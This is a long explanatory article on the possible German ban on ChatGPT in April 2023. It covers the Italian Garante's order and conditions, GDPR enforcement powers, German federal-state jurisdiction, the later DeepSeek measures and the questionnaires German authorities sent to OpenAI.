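# The possible German ban on ChatGPT in April 2023: Ulrich Kelber's statement, the state inquiries and the European task force

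## The Italian order and what Kelber's office said

In early April 2023, news media in several countries reported that Germany might ban ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, though no ban followed. The reports were based on a short remark in the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* of 3 April from the office of Ulrich Kelber, a Social Democrat and former member of the Bundestag who had been Germany's federal data protection commissioner since 2019. Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI days earlier to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Kelber's office told the newspaper that similar action was possible in principle in Germany.

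Both the order and the remark rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, which applies in every member state. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a customer's card number or a sentence on a web page about what a named person did last year. Anyone who collects, stores or otherwise uses such data needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. The best known is consent, but a company can also rely on its "legitimate interest", without asking anyone, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. The company must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate, and respond when they ask for a correction or deletion.

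Supervisory authorities, which are public bodies independent of the government, enforce these rules. They can demand answers from a company, order it to change its practices and fine it. Under Article 58(2)(f) they can also restrict or stop a use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The press called this a ban, though the legal term is a limitation on processing. Italy's authority is the Garante. Germany has a federal authority, which Kelber headed, and several state authorities.

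This law applies to chatbots, even though they contain no obvious file on anybody, because they involve personal data at several points. Developers train the underlying language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web and much of it about people. Users then type in more personal data, about themselves and others. The Decoder's *Generative AI tears a hole in existing copyright and privacy laws*, an article published around the time of the Italian order, noted that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to use such input to improve its services. The chatbot's answers may also contain true or false statements about real people.

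In *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023), its June reply to a parliamentary question, the German federal government (Bundesregierung) stated flatly that OpenAI's processing of personal data fell under the GDPR. The only real dispute over whether the GDPR applies concerns the model itself, as distinct from the service around it. Hamburg's state authority, the HmbBfDI (2024), later argued that a language model as such stores no personal data. Even on that view, the GDPR covers the training, the users' messages and the answers.

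### The order of 30 March

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users excerpts of other people's conversations and exposed paying subscribers' payment details. OpenAI told one customer by email that the bug had exposed names, billing addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers for nine hours. The Financial Times saw the email, and the US broadcaster VOA carried a Reuters report summarising it.

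Ten days later, on 30 March, the Garante issued its decision no. 112, and it announced the order on 31 March. Only the German remark falls in April. In the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), the text of the decision, the authority gave these grounds:

- OpenAI gave no information to its users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and using it to train its algorithms.
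- What ChatGPT produced about people did not always match the real data, which made the processing inaccurate.
- OpenAI did not check ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over. Younger children could therefore get answers wholly unsuited to their development.

The Garante concluded from this that OpenAI was violating Articles 5 (basic principles, including accuracy), 6 (legal grounds), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information for the people concerned) and 25 (data protection by design).

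The objection about accuracy had the widest implications. Fortune (2023) called the provision behind it relatively obscure and said it posed a new kind of legal hurdle for generative AI, since these models regularly make things up. While a company can write a missing privacy notice in a week, no developer in 2023 could promise that a language model would never invent a fact about a person.

The Garante's order does not mention the leak, although the authority put it near the top of its press release, which VareseNews (2023) reprinted, and many reports treated it as the reason for the ban. The leak did prompt the inquiry. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that closed the case, traces the proceedings to press reports about the bug of 20 March. But in the order, the Garante objected to the ordinary running of the service, and fixing the bug would not have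 resolved those objections.

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, adopted the order alone under an urgency rule. It would have lapsed if the full panel had not ratified it within 30 days, which the panel did on 8 April. The order was provisional, pending an inquiry that the authority had only just opened. It covered the data of everyone in Italy and took effect when OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to report what it had done and offer any justification. If it had defied the order, it could have faced a GDPR fine, and those responsible could have faced between three months and two years in prison under Italian law.

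The Garante's order forbade OpenAI to process the personal data of people in Italy. It did not tell the company to switch ChatGPT off, but a chatbot that has to process whatever its users type can hardly run on those terms. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered the Garante its cooperation, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. Visitors with Italian internet addresses saw a notice, preserved by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, that OpenAI had disabled the service "at the request of the Italian Garante". Private users could get round the block with a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. Businesses that had built ChatGPT into their work were worse off, as a manager at the travel company WeRoad complained to TNW (2023).

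### The conditions and the return

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April to propose a meeting, and its managers spoke with the panel by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company asked the authority to lift the order. The Garante responded with nine conditions, listed in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

OpenAI had to meet seven of the requirements by 30 April. It had to publish a notice explaining how it processed data for training and the logic behind that processing, written also for people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to link to its notice for users where they would see it before signing up. It had to give people in Italy an online tool for objecting to the use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties, and another for correcting false statements about themselves, or having their data erased if correction was not technically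 possible. To train on users' own data, OpenAI had to rely on consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with them. If it chose legitimate interest, it had to give users a way to object to that as well. Finally, it had to put everyone connecting from Italy through an age gate that would turn away anyone who entered an age under 18.

Two conditions had later deadlines. By 15 May OpenAI had to start an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that it had probably collected their data for training. By 31 May it had to submit a plan for proper age verification that would keep out children under 13 and older minors whose parents had not agreed. The verification had to begin by 30 September.

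The list of conditions is milder than the order. On accuracy, the Garante required only correction on request, or erasure if correction wasn't possible, when it might have asked for something impossible. It ruled out one legal basis and let OpenAI choose between the other two, though it reserved the right to examine that choice afterwards in its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023). None of the conditions dealt with the security of chats or card details.

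ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted a new information page for users and for people whose data OpenAI had drawn from public sources. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, all European users got a form for keeping their chats out of training. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano quoted the Garante as saying that some of the new information and options also reached users outside Europe. People in Germany therefore benefited from the Italian order, although no German authority had issued one. Age verification and the information campaign were still outstanding, and the inquiry continued, ending much later in a fine and a court case.

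### The remark of 3 April

When *Handelsblatt* published Kelber's remark, ChatGPT had been offline in Italy for three days and the Garante had not yet set any conditions. Reuters reported the remark the same day. In the version VOA carried, Kelber said, "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany." He added that the matter would fall under state jurisdiction and that Germany had asked Italy for further information about its ban. He did not outline any plans for a German ban.

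*Germany could ban ChatGPT*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, attributes the remark to a different speaker, a spokeswoman for Kelber, in slightly different English ("a similar procedure" for "such action"). According to RT, she also said that there were currently no plans for a ban and that the office wanted the Italian information so it could pass it on to the state regulators. Neither statement appears in the Reuters report. *Germany may consider blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023), from the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, uses RT's wording but attributes the remark to the same speaker as Reuters.

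It is unclear from these reports who spoke, but the spokeswoman is somewhat more likely than Kelber himself. RT is the weakest outlet of the three, but its version is more specific, and journalists shorten "a spokeswoman for the commissioner" to "the commissioner" far more often than they do the reverse. The speaker's identity matters little, since the accounts agree on the substance and the words came from Kelber's office either way. It matters slightly more that Kelber names no plans in one report, while the spokeswoman denies in the other that there are any. Neither version is evidence that a ban was being prepared.

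The office's claims were modest. When it said a ban was possible in principle, it was describing legal powers that the GDPR gives every supervisory authority in the EU. It also said the matter belonged to the states, so the decision would not be its own. Thuringia's state authority, the TLfDI (2023), confirmed in mid-April that the states were responsible. The office's request to Italy was routine. The French and Irish authorities had also contacted the Garante, and nobody took this as a sign of an Irish ban.

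The headlines went further than what Kelber's office had said. iTnews Asia ran the Reuters story as *Germany could block ChatGPT if needed, says data protection chief*, though the quoted sentence does not contain "if needed". TNW reported that Kelber had told *Handelsblatt* Germany could "soon" follow Italy, but the fuller reports give no basis for "soon". The Independent's *Germany considers ChatGPT ban* went furthest. Its first sentence repeated the headline's claim and credited it to local reports, but the quotation two paragraphs later did not support it. Reuters had contributed slightly to the exaggeration by opening its story with Germany following in Italy's footsteps and leaving the qualifications until further down. It later included the German remark in a broader story, *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators* (2023), about European authorities studying whether to take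 harsher measures and whether to coordinate them.

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, the only part of the German government to comment at the time, opposed a ban. A spokesperson told *Handelsblatt* that Germany did not need to ban AI applications and should look for ways to safeguard values such as democracy and transparency. The ministry had no say in the matter. Members of the far-right AfD later asked the government whether it planned to block ChatGPT and whether it could act "like the Italian government". The government replied in June that any such decision lay with the independent data protection authorities. The members were also mistaken about Italy, where the Garante, not the government, had issued the order.

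### Kelber's statement to the Bundestag

Seven weeks after the remark, Kelber set out his views on generative AI at length and under his own name. The Bundestag's digital affairs committee had called a hearing for 24 May, and two days before it he answered the committee's questions in writing in the *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2023) from his office, the BfDI. He wrote that data protection rules apply from the moment anyone first processes personal data to develop, train or use any kind of AI system, and that they apply equally to the underlying models and the products built on them.

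Kelber was much less alarmed about the technology than the April headlines might suggest. The committee had asked about the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Kelber disagreed with the letter's claim that such systems cannot be reliably controlled, writing that they can be with suitable regulation and oversight. He doubted that a six-month pause would achieve much without overall coordination of the work to be done during it. He also disliked the idea that society should "adapt" to AI, and thought developers should instead build AI for the general good. But he supported much of the rest of the letter: strong regulation, competent authorities, liability for harm, labels on AI-generated content, and a duty on developers to disclose their training datasets and document their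 systems.

This is the position of a regulator who wants rules and the means to enforce them, and who sees little use in stopping things for its own sake. It fits the narrow reading of the April remark, but it does not prove what his office was thinking on 3 April, since by late May ChatGPT had returned to Italy and the mood had calmed.

Kelber and the Garante disagreed about how to protect children, though both started from the GDPR's special protection for minors. Kelber wanted developers to keep children's personal data out of generative AI, for instance by filtering the training data. For children who use chatbots, he saw some promise in built-in content limits, similar to a search engine's safe-search setting, but he put most weight on education involving parents and teachers. He rejected hard barriers in the name of what he called "(supposed)" youth protection, such as requiring users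 to identify themselves before using the service. He wrote that this requirement would make anonymous use impossible in practice.

Kelber's position conflicts with some of the Italian conditions more than others. The April age gate only asked users to enter an age, so it identified nobody and any twelve-year-old could get past it. Under the verification system due from September, OpenAI would have to establish that a user was over 13 and, for older minors, that a parent had agreed. The Garante did not prescribe a method. Asking for identity documents would have been very close to what Kelber refused. A check that confirmed a user's age without revealing a name would have met his stated objection about anonymity, though perhaps not his wider dislike of hard barriers. He did not mention the Italian order in his answer on minors, but he would have asked for something different from the age checks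 that Italy had made a condition for ChatGPT's return.

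## What a ban would have meant and who could have ordered it

When Kelber's office said "such action" was possible in Germany, it meant an order like the Garante's. Many Germans, including the AfD members who questioned the government, spoke instead of a *Sperrung* (block), which suggests cutting off access to a website.

The German equivalent of the Italian order would have been an order under Article 58(2)(f) GDPR forbidding OpenAI to process the personal data of people in Germany. The article allows "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", with a ban as the most severe form of limitation. Such an order restricts how data is used, but does not outlaw a product or make it an offence to use one. The table compares it with four other measures that people often confused with it in the debate.

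| Measure | Legal basis | Effect | Italy, spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation on processing | Article 58(2)(f) GDPR | The company must restrict or stop a use of personal data | The Garante's order of 30 March |
| Technical block of a website | None in the GDPR | Internet providers stop their customers from reaching the site | Nobody ordered one |
| Withdrawal by the company | None needed | The company closes its service to a country | OpenAI turned away Italian internet addresses |
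| Fine | Articles 58(2)(i) and 83 GDPR | The company pays, but need not stop unless an authority also orders it to | The Garante threatened one if OpenAI defied the order |
| Information request | Article 58(1) GDPR | The company must answer questions while the service runs on | The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report |

In *Squaring the Circle*, an article on the German site Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier (2023) distinguished between the order, the withdrawal and the fine. She put the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. The distinction matters because an authority can order much less than Italy did. It could, for example, forbid OpenAI to train on users' chats but leave the chatbot running, which few people would call a ban.

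The claim that Germany could do the same as Italy holds only if five things are true:

1. The GDPR applied to OpenAI, although the company had no office in the EU.
2. No other country's authority had the lead, so German authorities could act by themselves.
3. Some German authority had power over a private company like OpenAI.
4. OpenAI had broken the rules, or an authority had good enough reason to think so.
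5. Stopping the processing was a proportionate response.

### Why every authority could act

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR covers companies outside the EU when they process data in connection with offering goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU. OpenAI let people in Germany open accounts and sold them subscriptions. In its reply of June 2023, the German federal government said OpenAI was also subject to the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which supplements the GDPR.

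The training is a harder case than the service because OpenAI had collected much of the text for it before ChatGPT had any German users, and lawyers can dispute whether that collection was connected with a service offered later. A German authority could have avoided this dispute by limiting its order to the chatbot's operation.

Normally a large technology company deals with one main authority in the EU. Under the one-stop-shop rule in Article 56, the Irish authority leads on cross-border cases if a company has its main or only EU establishment in Ireland. The other authorities can comment and object, and the European Data Protection Board settles remaining disputes. The other authorities can act alone only in exceptional cases, for example by adopting an urgent provisional measure under Article 66, which lasts three months at most.

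This rule did not protect OpenAI in April 2023 because it requires an establishment in the EU, and the company had none until February 2024, when it gained one in Ireland. Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, said in an Oslo lecture in August 2023, *AI and Data Protection*, that all supervisory authorities were therefore competent, which in Germany meant all the state authorities (Hansen 2023).

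### Why Kelber could not have issued the order

Section 40 of the BDSG gives the 16 state authorities oversight of private companies. The federal commissioner oversees federal bodies and, among companies, only telecommunications and postal firms. Kelber could therefore have objected if a federal ministry had entered personal data into ChatGPT, but he could not have ordered OpenAI to stop processing the German public's data.

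His office's role still included asking Italy for information and passing it on to the states. Under the BDSG, the federal commissioner represents Germany on the European Data Protection Board and serves as the central contact point for authorities abroad.

Governments had even less say than Kelber. In its June reply to the AfD, the German federal government left any measure against OpenAI to the independent supervisory authorities, though it said other authorities might also decide, depending on their subject area. It did not call a ban impossible or unwise.

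State governments are in the same position. In August 2024 Hesse's interior minister, Roman Poseck, told the state parliament that only Hesse's commissioner could check companies, stop unlawful processing and impose sanctions. The state government could not examine OpenAI or instruct the commissioner.

### Whether the grounds were good enough

A German authority that copied the Italian order would have had to defend the Italian reasoning, which had critics from the start. Within days of the order, the Berlin lawyer Niko Härting objected to each of its four main grounds in a blog post, *Tutti Frutti guaranteed*.

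Härting objected that the Garante had not explained its position on the legal basis. Nobody can get consent from everyone who appears in a training set, he argued, so requiring it would end AI in Europe. That left legitimate interest, and he could not find in the order why OpenAI was not entitled to rely on it. Ruschemeier offered a reason. She wrote that people who put something online neither expect nor intend a company to train a language model on it, and that a single company was profiting from the data of millions who had no control over this.

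She also pointed to data that Article 9 specially protects, such as information about health or political opinions. Legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing such data, and mass collection from the web does not filter it out. This is the stronger of her two arguments because it does not depend on weighing interests. Article 9 has an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, but it does not cover what others have written about them. Still, Härting had a point about the order, because an authority has to give its reasons in its own decision, and a German court would have looked for them there. The Garante itself soon allowed OpenAI to invoke legitimate interest, subject to a later check.

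Both lawyers thought that OpenAI could not notify each person in its training data. Härting concluded that the Garante was demanding the impossible, while Ruschemeier concluded that OpenAI could not comply with the law, and that a law built around individuals fits badly with models trained on everybody's data. Neither discussed an exception in Article 14 of the GDPR, which covers data that a company has collected from somewhere other than the person concerned. The company does not have to send individual notices if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided that it protects people in other ways, including by publishing the information. OpenAI had not published the information in any adequate form, and the Garante went on to require a public notice.

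Härting and Ruschemeier also disagree about accuracy. Härting wrote that nobody had yet argued that every inaccuracy justifies an immediate ban. The wording of Article 5 helps his case, because it requires only "every reasonable step" to correct or erase wrong data. Ruschemeier replied, in effect, that this kind of harm is new because the model attaches new statements to a person, who has no influence over them, and even a correct guess can affect that person's rights. The Bundesregierung took no position on ChatGPT's errors but confirmed in June that the authorities' powers cover the accuracy of personal data.

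Härting's strongest argument was about age checks. Article 8 sets conditions for a child's consent, and he found no general duty in it to verify the age of every user of an online service. Ruschemeier conceded that lawyers dispute how much checking the article requires, and thought age checks were the easiest of the problems to fix.

A German authority did not need to win on all four points, since one serious breach is enough for corrective action. The missing information was the safest ground for an order, and the specially protected data in the training set was a plausible one. An order based on ChatGPT's false answers or the age of its users would have been much easier to challenge.

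### Whether an order would have been proportionate

Under the GDPR and German administrative law, an authority that finds a breach has to choose a measure that can achieve its purpose, goes no further than necessary and places a reasonable burden on the company. A breach therefore does not by itself justify the harshest measure. The authority also has to hear the company first unless the matter is too urgent. Milder measures were available, such as ordering the company under Article 58(2)(d) to bring its processing into line with the law by a deadline.

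The best-known German objection to the Italian order came in an open letter to OpenAI, *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, published on the website of the GDD, a German data protection association. Stefan Brink, Rolf Schwartmann and Axel Voss called Italy's step inappropriate because it was premature. They wrote that the authorities did not yet have a clear picture of how the product worked and that the state should not act "ins Blaue hinein" (on a guess). Schwartmann chaired the GDD, but the three men signed as individuals. Voss was a conservative member of the European Parliament. Brink's signature carries particular weight because he had been the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg and so had held the power to order a ban.

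Most of the letter lists what Brink and colleagues thought OpenAI should tell the public: where the training data came from, what it did with users' input, how it would finance the service and who would be liable for false answers. They closed by asking for a prompt reply so that nobody would have to prohibit the service or impose fines on OpenAI or its users. They thus accepted a ban only as a last resort.

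The regulators' ignorance could also justify a temporary order. Article 5(2) GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so their ignorance was partly OpenAI's own failing, and a temporary order is one way to protect people until the company answers. Events in Italy give this view some support, since OpenAI made substantial changes within four weeks of the order there. But nobody knows whether a deadline and the threat of an order would have worked as well, without cutting off a whole country.

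Ruschemeier found most of the Italian grounds convincing, but she also doubted whether a ban leaves enough room for innovation when an authority balances the interests. Urgency was difficult to establish because ChatGPT had been on the market for four months by then, and OpenAI had already fixed the bug that exposed chats and card details. Hansen described the German approach as slower, with authorities first gathering information, preferably through joint questionnaires, and then deciding which corrective powers to use based on the findings.

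The case never reached a court, but a complete stop would probably have been hard to defend in a German court in early April 2023. A narrower order, such as a ban on training with users' chats until OpenAI had properly informed them, would probably have stood a better chance.

In May 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority used the urgency procedure to forbid Facebook, for three months, to process German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. Härting's claim in his post that no German data protection official would have dared to do what the Garante did was therefore too sweeping. But the European Data Protection Board declined to make the Hamburg order permanent or extend it across Europe, which may have made other German authorities more cautious.

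### If one state had acted alone

Suppose that Schleswig-Holstein's authority had copied the Italian order in mid-April 2023. No state did, so the following is inference from general rules.

The order would have bound only OpenAI. Internet providers would not have had to block the site, and the other 15 state authorities would not have had to follow suit. A firm in Kiel that used ChatGPT for its customers' letters might well have lost the service, and it would have remained responsible for its own use of their data.

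A ban ordered by Schleswig-Holstein's authority would probably have covered only people in that state, because a state authority's power ends at the state border. Hamburg's Facebook order applied to users throughout Germany because Facebook's German subsidiary was in Hamburg, which made the Hamburg authority responsible for the whole country. OpenAI had no German office that could have given one state's authority the same role.

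Complying with a ban in only one state would have been nearly impossible. An internet address usually reveals a user's country, but it is much less reliable for identifying the federal state, especially on a mobile phone. OpenAI had billing addresses only for paying customers. It could have asked everyone in Germany where they lived and trusted the answers, but it would still have been unclear how to treat a commuter who lived in Schleswig-Holstein and worked in Hamburg. OpenAI could not have sorted the training data by the home state of the people in it. Its realistic choices were to withdraw from all of Germany, negotiate or sue. One state could therefore have caused the whole country to lose ChatGPT, despite having no authority over most of it, which is a good reason for the states to have acted together.

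If OpenAI had sued, the case would have gone to an administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein. A challenge to an official order normally suspends it until the court rules, but the authority can prevent this by declaring the order immediately enforceable and giving reasons. OpenAI would then have had to ask the court to restore the suspension. The judges would have quickly assessed who was likely to win and which side could better wait for a full ruling, and they could have suspended all or part of the order. This would not have affected the Italian order, any order from another German state or the company's duties under the GDPR.

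### The same word in the DeepSeek case

The same distinctions applied in 2025 to the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Like OpenAI two years earlier, DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act. On 30 January the Garante ordered the companies behind the chatbot to stop processing the data of people in Italy, again with immediate effect. They had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

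This was legally the same measure as the ChatGPT order, and the press again called it a ban, but the practical effect was different. OpenAI had blocked access from all of Italy. This time, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, but press reports at the time described the website as still reachable from Italy. An order under Article 58(2)(f) depends on the company's compliance, and when the company denies that the law applies, the authority has few other ways to enforce it.

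Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, took a different approach. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of user data to China lawful, stop them, or remove its app from the German app stores. When the company did not comply, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Such a report obliges a platform to examine the content and decide what to do about it, but not to remove it.

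Kamp had not limited any processing, blocked a website or imposed a fine, though headlines presented this too as a German ban or an attempt at one. Her report could still have an effect outside her own state, because Apple and Google run national stores and can remove an app for all of Germany. A similar report could not have done as much against ChatGPT in April 2023, because people used the chatbot through its website and OpenAI did not release its first ChatGPT app until May.

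### Plans to give the power to the federal commissioner

The division of powers that prevented Kelber from deciding on a ban may not last. On 2 December 2026 the federal cabinet adopted two pages of key points for moving data protection oversight of business "as completely as possible" to the federal commissioner. According to *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (Cornelißen, 2026), the states would keep oversight of their own public bodies and the non-commercial private sphere, such as clubs. *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (Dachwitz, 2026) recounts that the governing parties had agreed in their coalition treaty to pool oversight of business "in the interest of the economy", and that companies had long complained that the states interpret the same rules differently.

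The cabinet has yet to adopt a bill that would turn the key points into law. The federal and state governments agreed in December 2025 to complete a reform by the end of 2027, and a spokesman for the federal commissioner considers a transfer feasible from 2028. Funding is also uncertain. The state authorities once estimated that the federal office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, while Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal commissioner at the time, spoke of between several dozen and a little over a hundred extra posts. Dachwitz notes that the government's paper gives no figure and makes the whole plan subject to funding.

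The states oppose the plan. Their authorities call it legally unsound and expensive, and in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026) they recommend a rival bill. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, decided on 10 July to introduce that bill, the *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026). It would keep the state authorities but make the result of one authority's examination of a matter binding on the others. Hamburg's original motion in the Bundesrat gave systems used nationwide as a prime example of duplicated work, and ChatGPT is plainly such a system. The federal government believes it can pass its own reform without the Bundesrat's consent.

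Either model would remove much of the difficulty of a state acting alone. Under the government's plan, the federal commissioner could issue one order for the whole country. Under the Bundesrat's bill, one state's findings would count in all 16, though each state might still have to issue its own order. The change would matter less for OpenAI now than in 2023, because the company's Irish establishment gives the Irish authority the lead. It would matter most for companies that, like DeepSeek in 2025, offer a chatbot in Germany from outside the EU.

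## What the German state authorities asked OpenAI

The state authorities decided to question OpenAI before taking any other decision. Hesse's commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, announced an inquiry on 13 April 2023. He shared the Garante's concerns, but warned that "hasty assessments would not take sufficient account of the importance of the issues", according to a translation in the law firm Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023). A day later Thuringia's commissioner, Lutz Hasse, published almost the same sentence in German, so the authorities had probably agreed on a common text.

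Hasse said the rule of law required asking OpenAI first, because he could not assess ChatGPT without knowing where its data came from, how the algorithms worked and whether OpenAI passed data to third parties with commercial interests. He was also waiting for developments in Italy, where OpenAI had a deadline, and hoped to know more by the end of the month.

This was a good reason for caution on only some of the Italian grounds. People outside OpenAI could not tell what was in the training data, but they could check whether the company had published a notice for the people in that data and whether it asked new users their age.

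The Data Protection Conference (DSK), where the federal and state authorities agree on common positions, coordinated the inquiry. Schleswig-Holstein chaired the DSK in 2023, and the heads of the authorities met online almost every week, according to *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024), the annual report of the state's data protection authority (ULD). The DSK cannot question a company or give it orders, so the authorities worked out the questions together and sent them to OpenAI under their own powers. Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, headed the DSK's task force on AI.

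### The first questionnaire

Hesse's authority announced on 19 April that it had sent OpenAI its questions. Schleswig-Holstein's authority published the questionnaire the same day, after a freedom of information request. DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein* (2023) lists Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate among the states that sent the questionnaire. On 24 April Baden-Württemberg's authority announced that it had also approached OpenAI. It pointed out that users' questions can reveal their political or religious interests, or details of their family and sex lives.

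Marit Hansen, Schleswig-Holstein's commissioner, told the news agency AFP that the authorities expected answers by 11 June, according to The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*. Clyde & Co gives different dates for Hesse, with a questionnaire dated 1 June and answers due by 30 June. The firm also records the April request, so the June questionnaire may have been a renewed request or an extension.

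The authorities asked OpenAI about collecting personal data from public sources, training on it, storing it, and processing the data of ChatGPT's users. They arranged the questions under eight headings.

| Heading | What the authorities wanted to know | GDPR duty behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of data processing | How ChatGPT complies with the basic principles, and how long OpenAI stores personal data | Article 5: use data only for stated purposes, collect no more than necessary, keep it accurate, delete it in time |
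| Lawfulness | Which legal bases OpenAI relies on | Article 6, and Article 9 for specially protected data |
| Rights and transparency | Whether OpenAI tells people that they can see, correct or delete their data, and how they can do so | Articles 12 to 22 |
| Security, and data protection by design and by default | Which measures protect personal data against risks | Articles 25 and 32 |
| Impact assessment | Whether OpenAI had carried one out and had the risks under control | Article 35: assess high-risk processing before starting it |
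| Children and young people | Which age limit applies, and how OpenAI protects minors | Article 8 on children's consent, and the special protection of minors throughout the GDPR |
| Transfers outside the EU | Where the data goes, and on what terms | Articles 44 to 49 |
| Use by other services or companies | Who else uses the data | Articles 26 and 28 on sharing responsibility, Articles 13 and 14 on naming recipients |

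The question about the impact assessment was the simplest for OpenAI to answer and potentially the most damaging. A company must complete the assessment before it starts any data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If OpenAI had not done one, the authorities could have found a breach without settling any dispute about how language models work.

Hesse asked about the protection of under-16s, while OpenAI's terms allowed users from 13. Article 8 of the GDPR sets 16 as the age at which children can consent for themselves to online services. Member states may lower it to 13, but Germany has kept it at 16.

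The questions about data transfers became somewhat less important while OpenAI was answering. In April 2023 the EU had no general decision that data was adequately protected in the United States, so anyone sending data there needed other safeguards. On 10 July the European Commission adopted such a decision for US companies that sign up to its rules.

The last heading mattered to every firm that wanted to build ChatGPT into its products. In their open letter, Brink and colleagues had reminded OpenAI that companies and public bodies using its software are themselves responsible under data protection law and depend on the manufacturer for information. Without that information, a German insurer that used ChatGPT for its help desk could not tell customers what happened to their messages.

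### What a satisfactory answer on training would have needed

OpenAI told the Garante in April that its legal basis for training on its users' data was legitimate interest. According to the law firm activeMind.legal, it relies on the same basis for data collected from the web. A company that relies on legitimate interest has to identify the interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

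Suppose a woman wrote about her brother's depression on a public forum, under her own name, and OpenAI collected the page. To justify using it, OpenAI would have had to tell the authorities which kinds of sites it collected from, why the model needed text with names in it, and whether it could have removed the names at reasonable cost. In weighing the interests, it would also have had to consider that she wrote for other members of the forum and had no reason to expect that her post would be used to train a language model.

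The brother's case is harder because the post is about his health and he did not publish it himself. OpenAI would have had to name an applicable exception in Article 9 or prove that it filters out such passages before training, rather than rely on legitimate interest alone.

OpenAI would also have had to show that people can object effectively. In her Oslo lecture, Hansen asked whether people can opt out in practice. The brother probably doesn't know that the post exists, let alone that it is in a training set. If he finds out after the training, an objection may keep the post out of the next model, but it does not obviously change the one already in use.

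### What a satisfactory answer on correction would have needed

As a second example, suppose ChatGPT falsely tells users that a named teacher in Kiel has a conviction for theft. She can demand a correction under Article 16 and, in many cases, deletion under Article 17, and the company normally has a month to respond. In an ordinary database, a clerk would open her record and change it.

A language model has no such record. Roßnagel explained why in the *Zweiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz*, the HBDI's annual report for 2023. During training, each sentence slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely one word is to follow another. In a text about classical music, the model gives "van" a very high probability after "Ludwig", and "Beethoven" after "van", but the full name is not stored anywhere as such. He wrote that changing what a model has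 learned is difficult because the connections formed in training can hardly ever be completely undone.

OpenAI had already conceded part of this in Italy, where it offered to erase inaccurate information about people but said it could not currently correct it. Roßnagel saw a possible solution in AI alignment, meaning methods that steer a system towards human goals and rules. These might at least prevent a model from repeating unlawful content. This would partly help the teacher, since ChatGPT would stop calling her a thief, but a crude filter on her name could also suppress true statements about her and anyone else with the same name.

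Hansen was sceptical about the technical remedies available in August 2023. She said the effects of OpenAI's removal form were unclear and that "unlearning", or making a trained model forget particular data, was a matter for research.

A satisfactory answer would therefore have required much more than a link to a form. OpenAI would have had to explain how it traces the cause of a false statement, which may be an incorrect web page or the model itself. It would have had to test whether the claim about the teacher returns when a user rephrases the question or asks in English, and whether the fix still works in the next version of the model. It would also have had to say what happens in other companies' products that use the same model.

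German authorities have not agreed on how much of this the law requires. The DSK wrote in guidance of 6 May 2024 that correction must be feasible in an AI application, for example by correcting data (quoted in Digitalakademie BW, 2024). Two months later HmbBfDI, which holds that models store no personal data, concluded that people's rights therefore cover a chatbot's input and output but not the model itself. On that view, a reliable output filter might be enough for the teacher. Roßnagel, by contrast, saw much to suggest that data protection law also covers the form in which a model holds what it has learned.

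### OpenAI's answers and the second round

OpenAI answered the first questionnaire, but the authorities disclosed little of its reply. In *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), the law firm Loschelder reported that the answers had raised new questions and that Kugelmann had drawn up a further questionnaire, which several authorities sent to OpenAI. Hesse's authority announced its second request on 24 October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert (2023), a database of digital regulation, and Rhineland-Palatinate's followed on 26 October. The Rhineland-Palatinate request had 79 questions, according to IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023).

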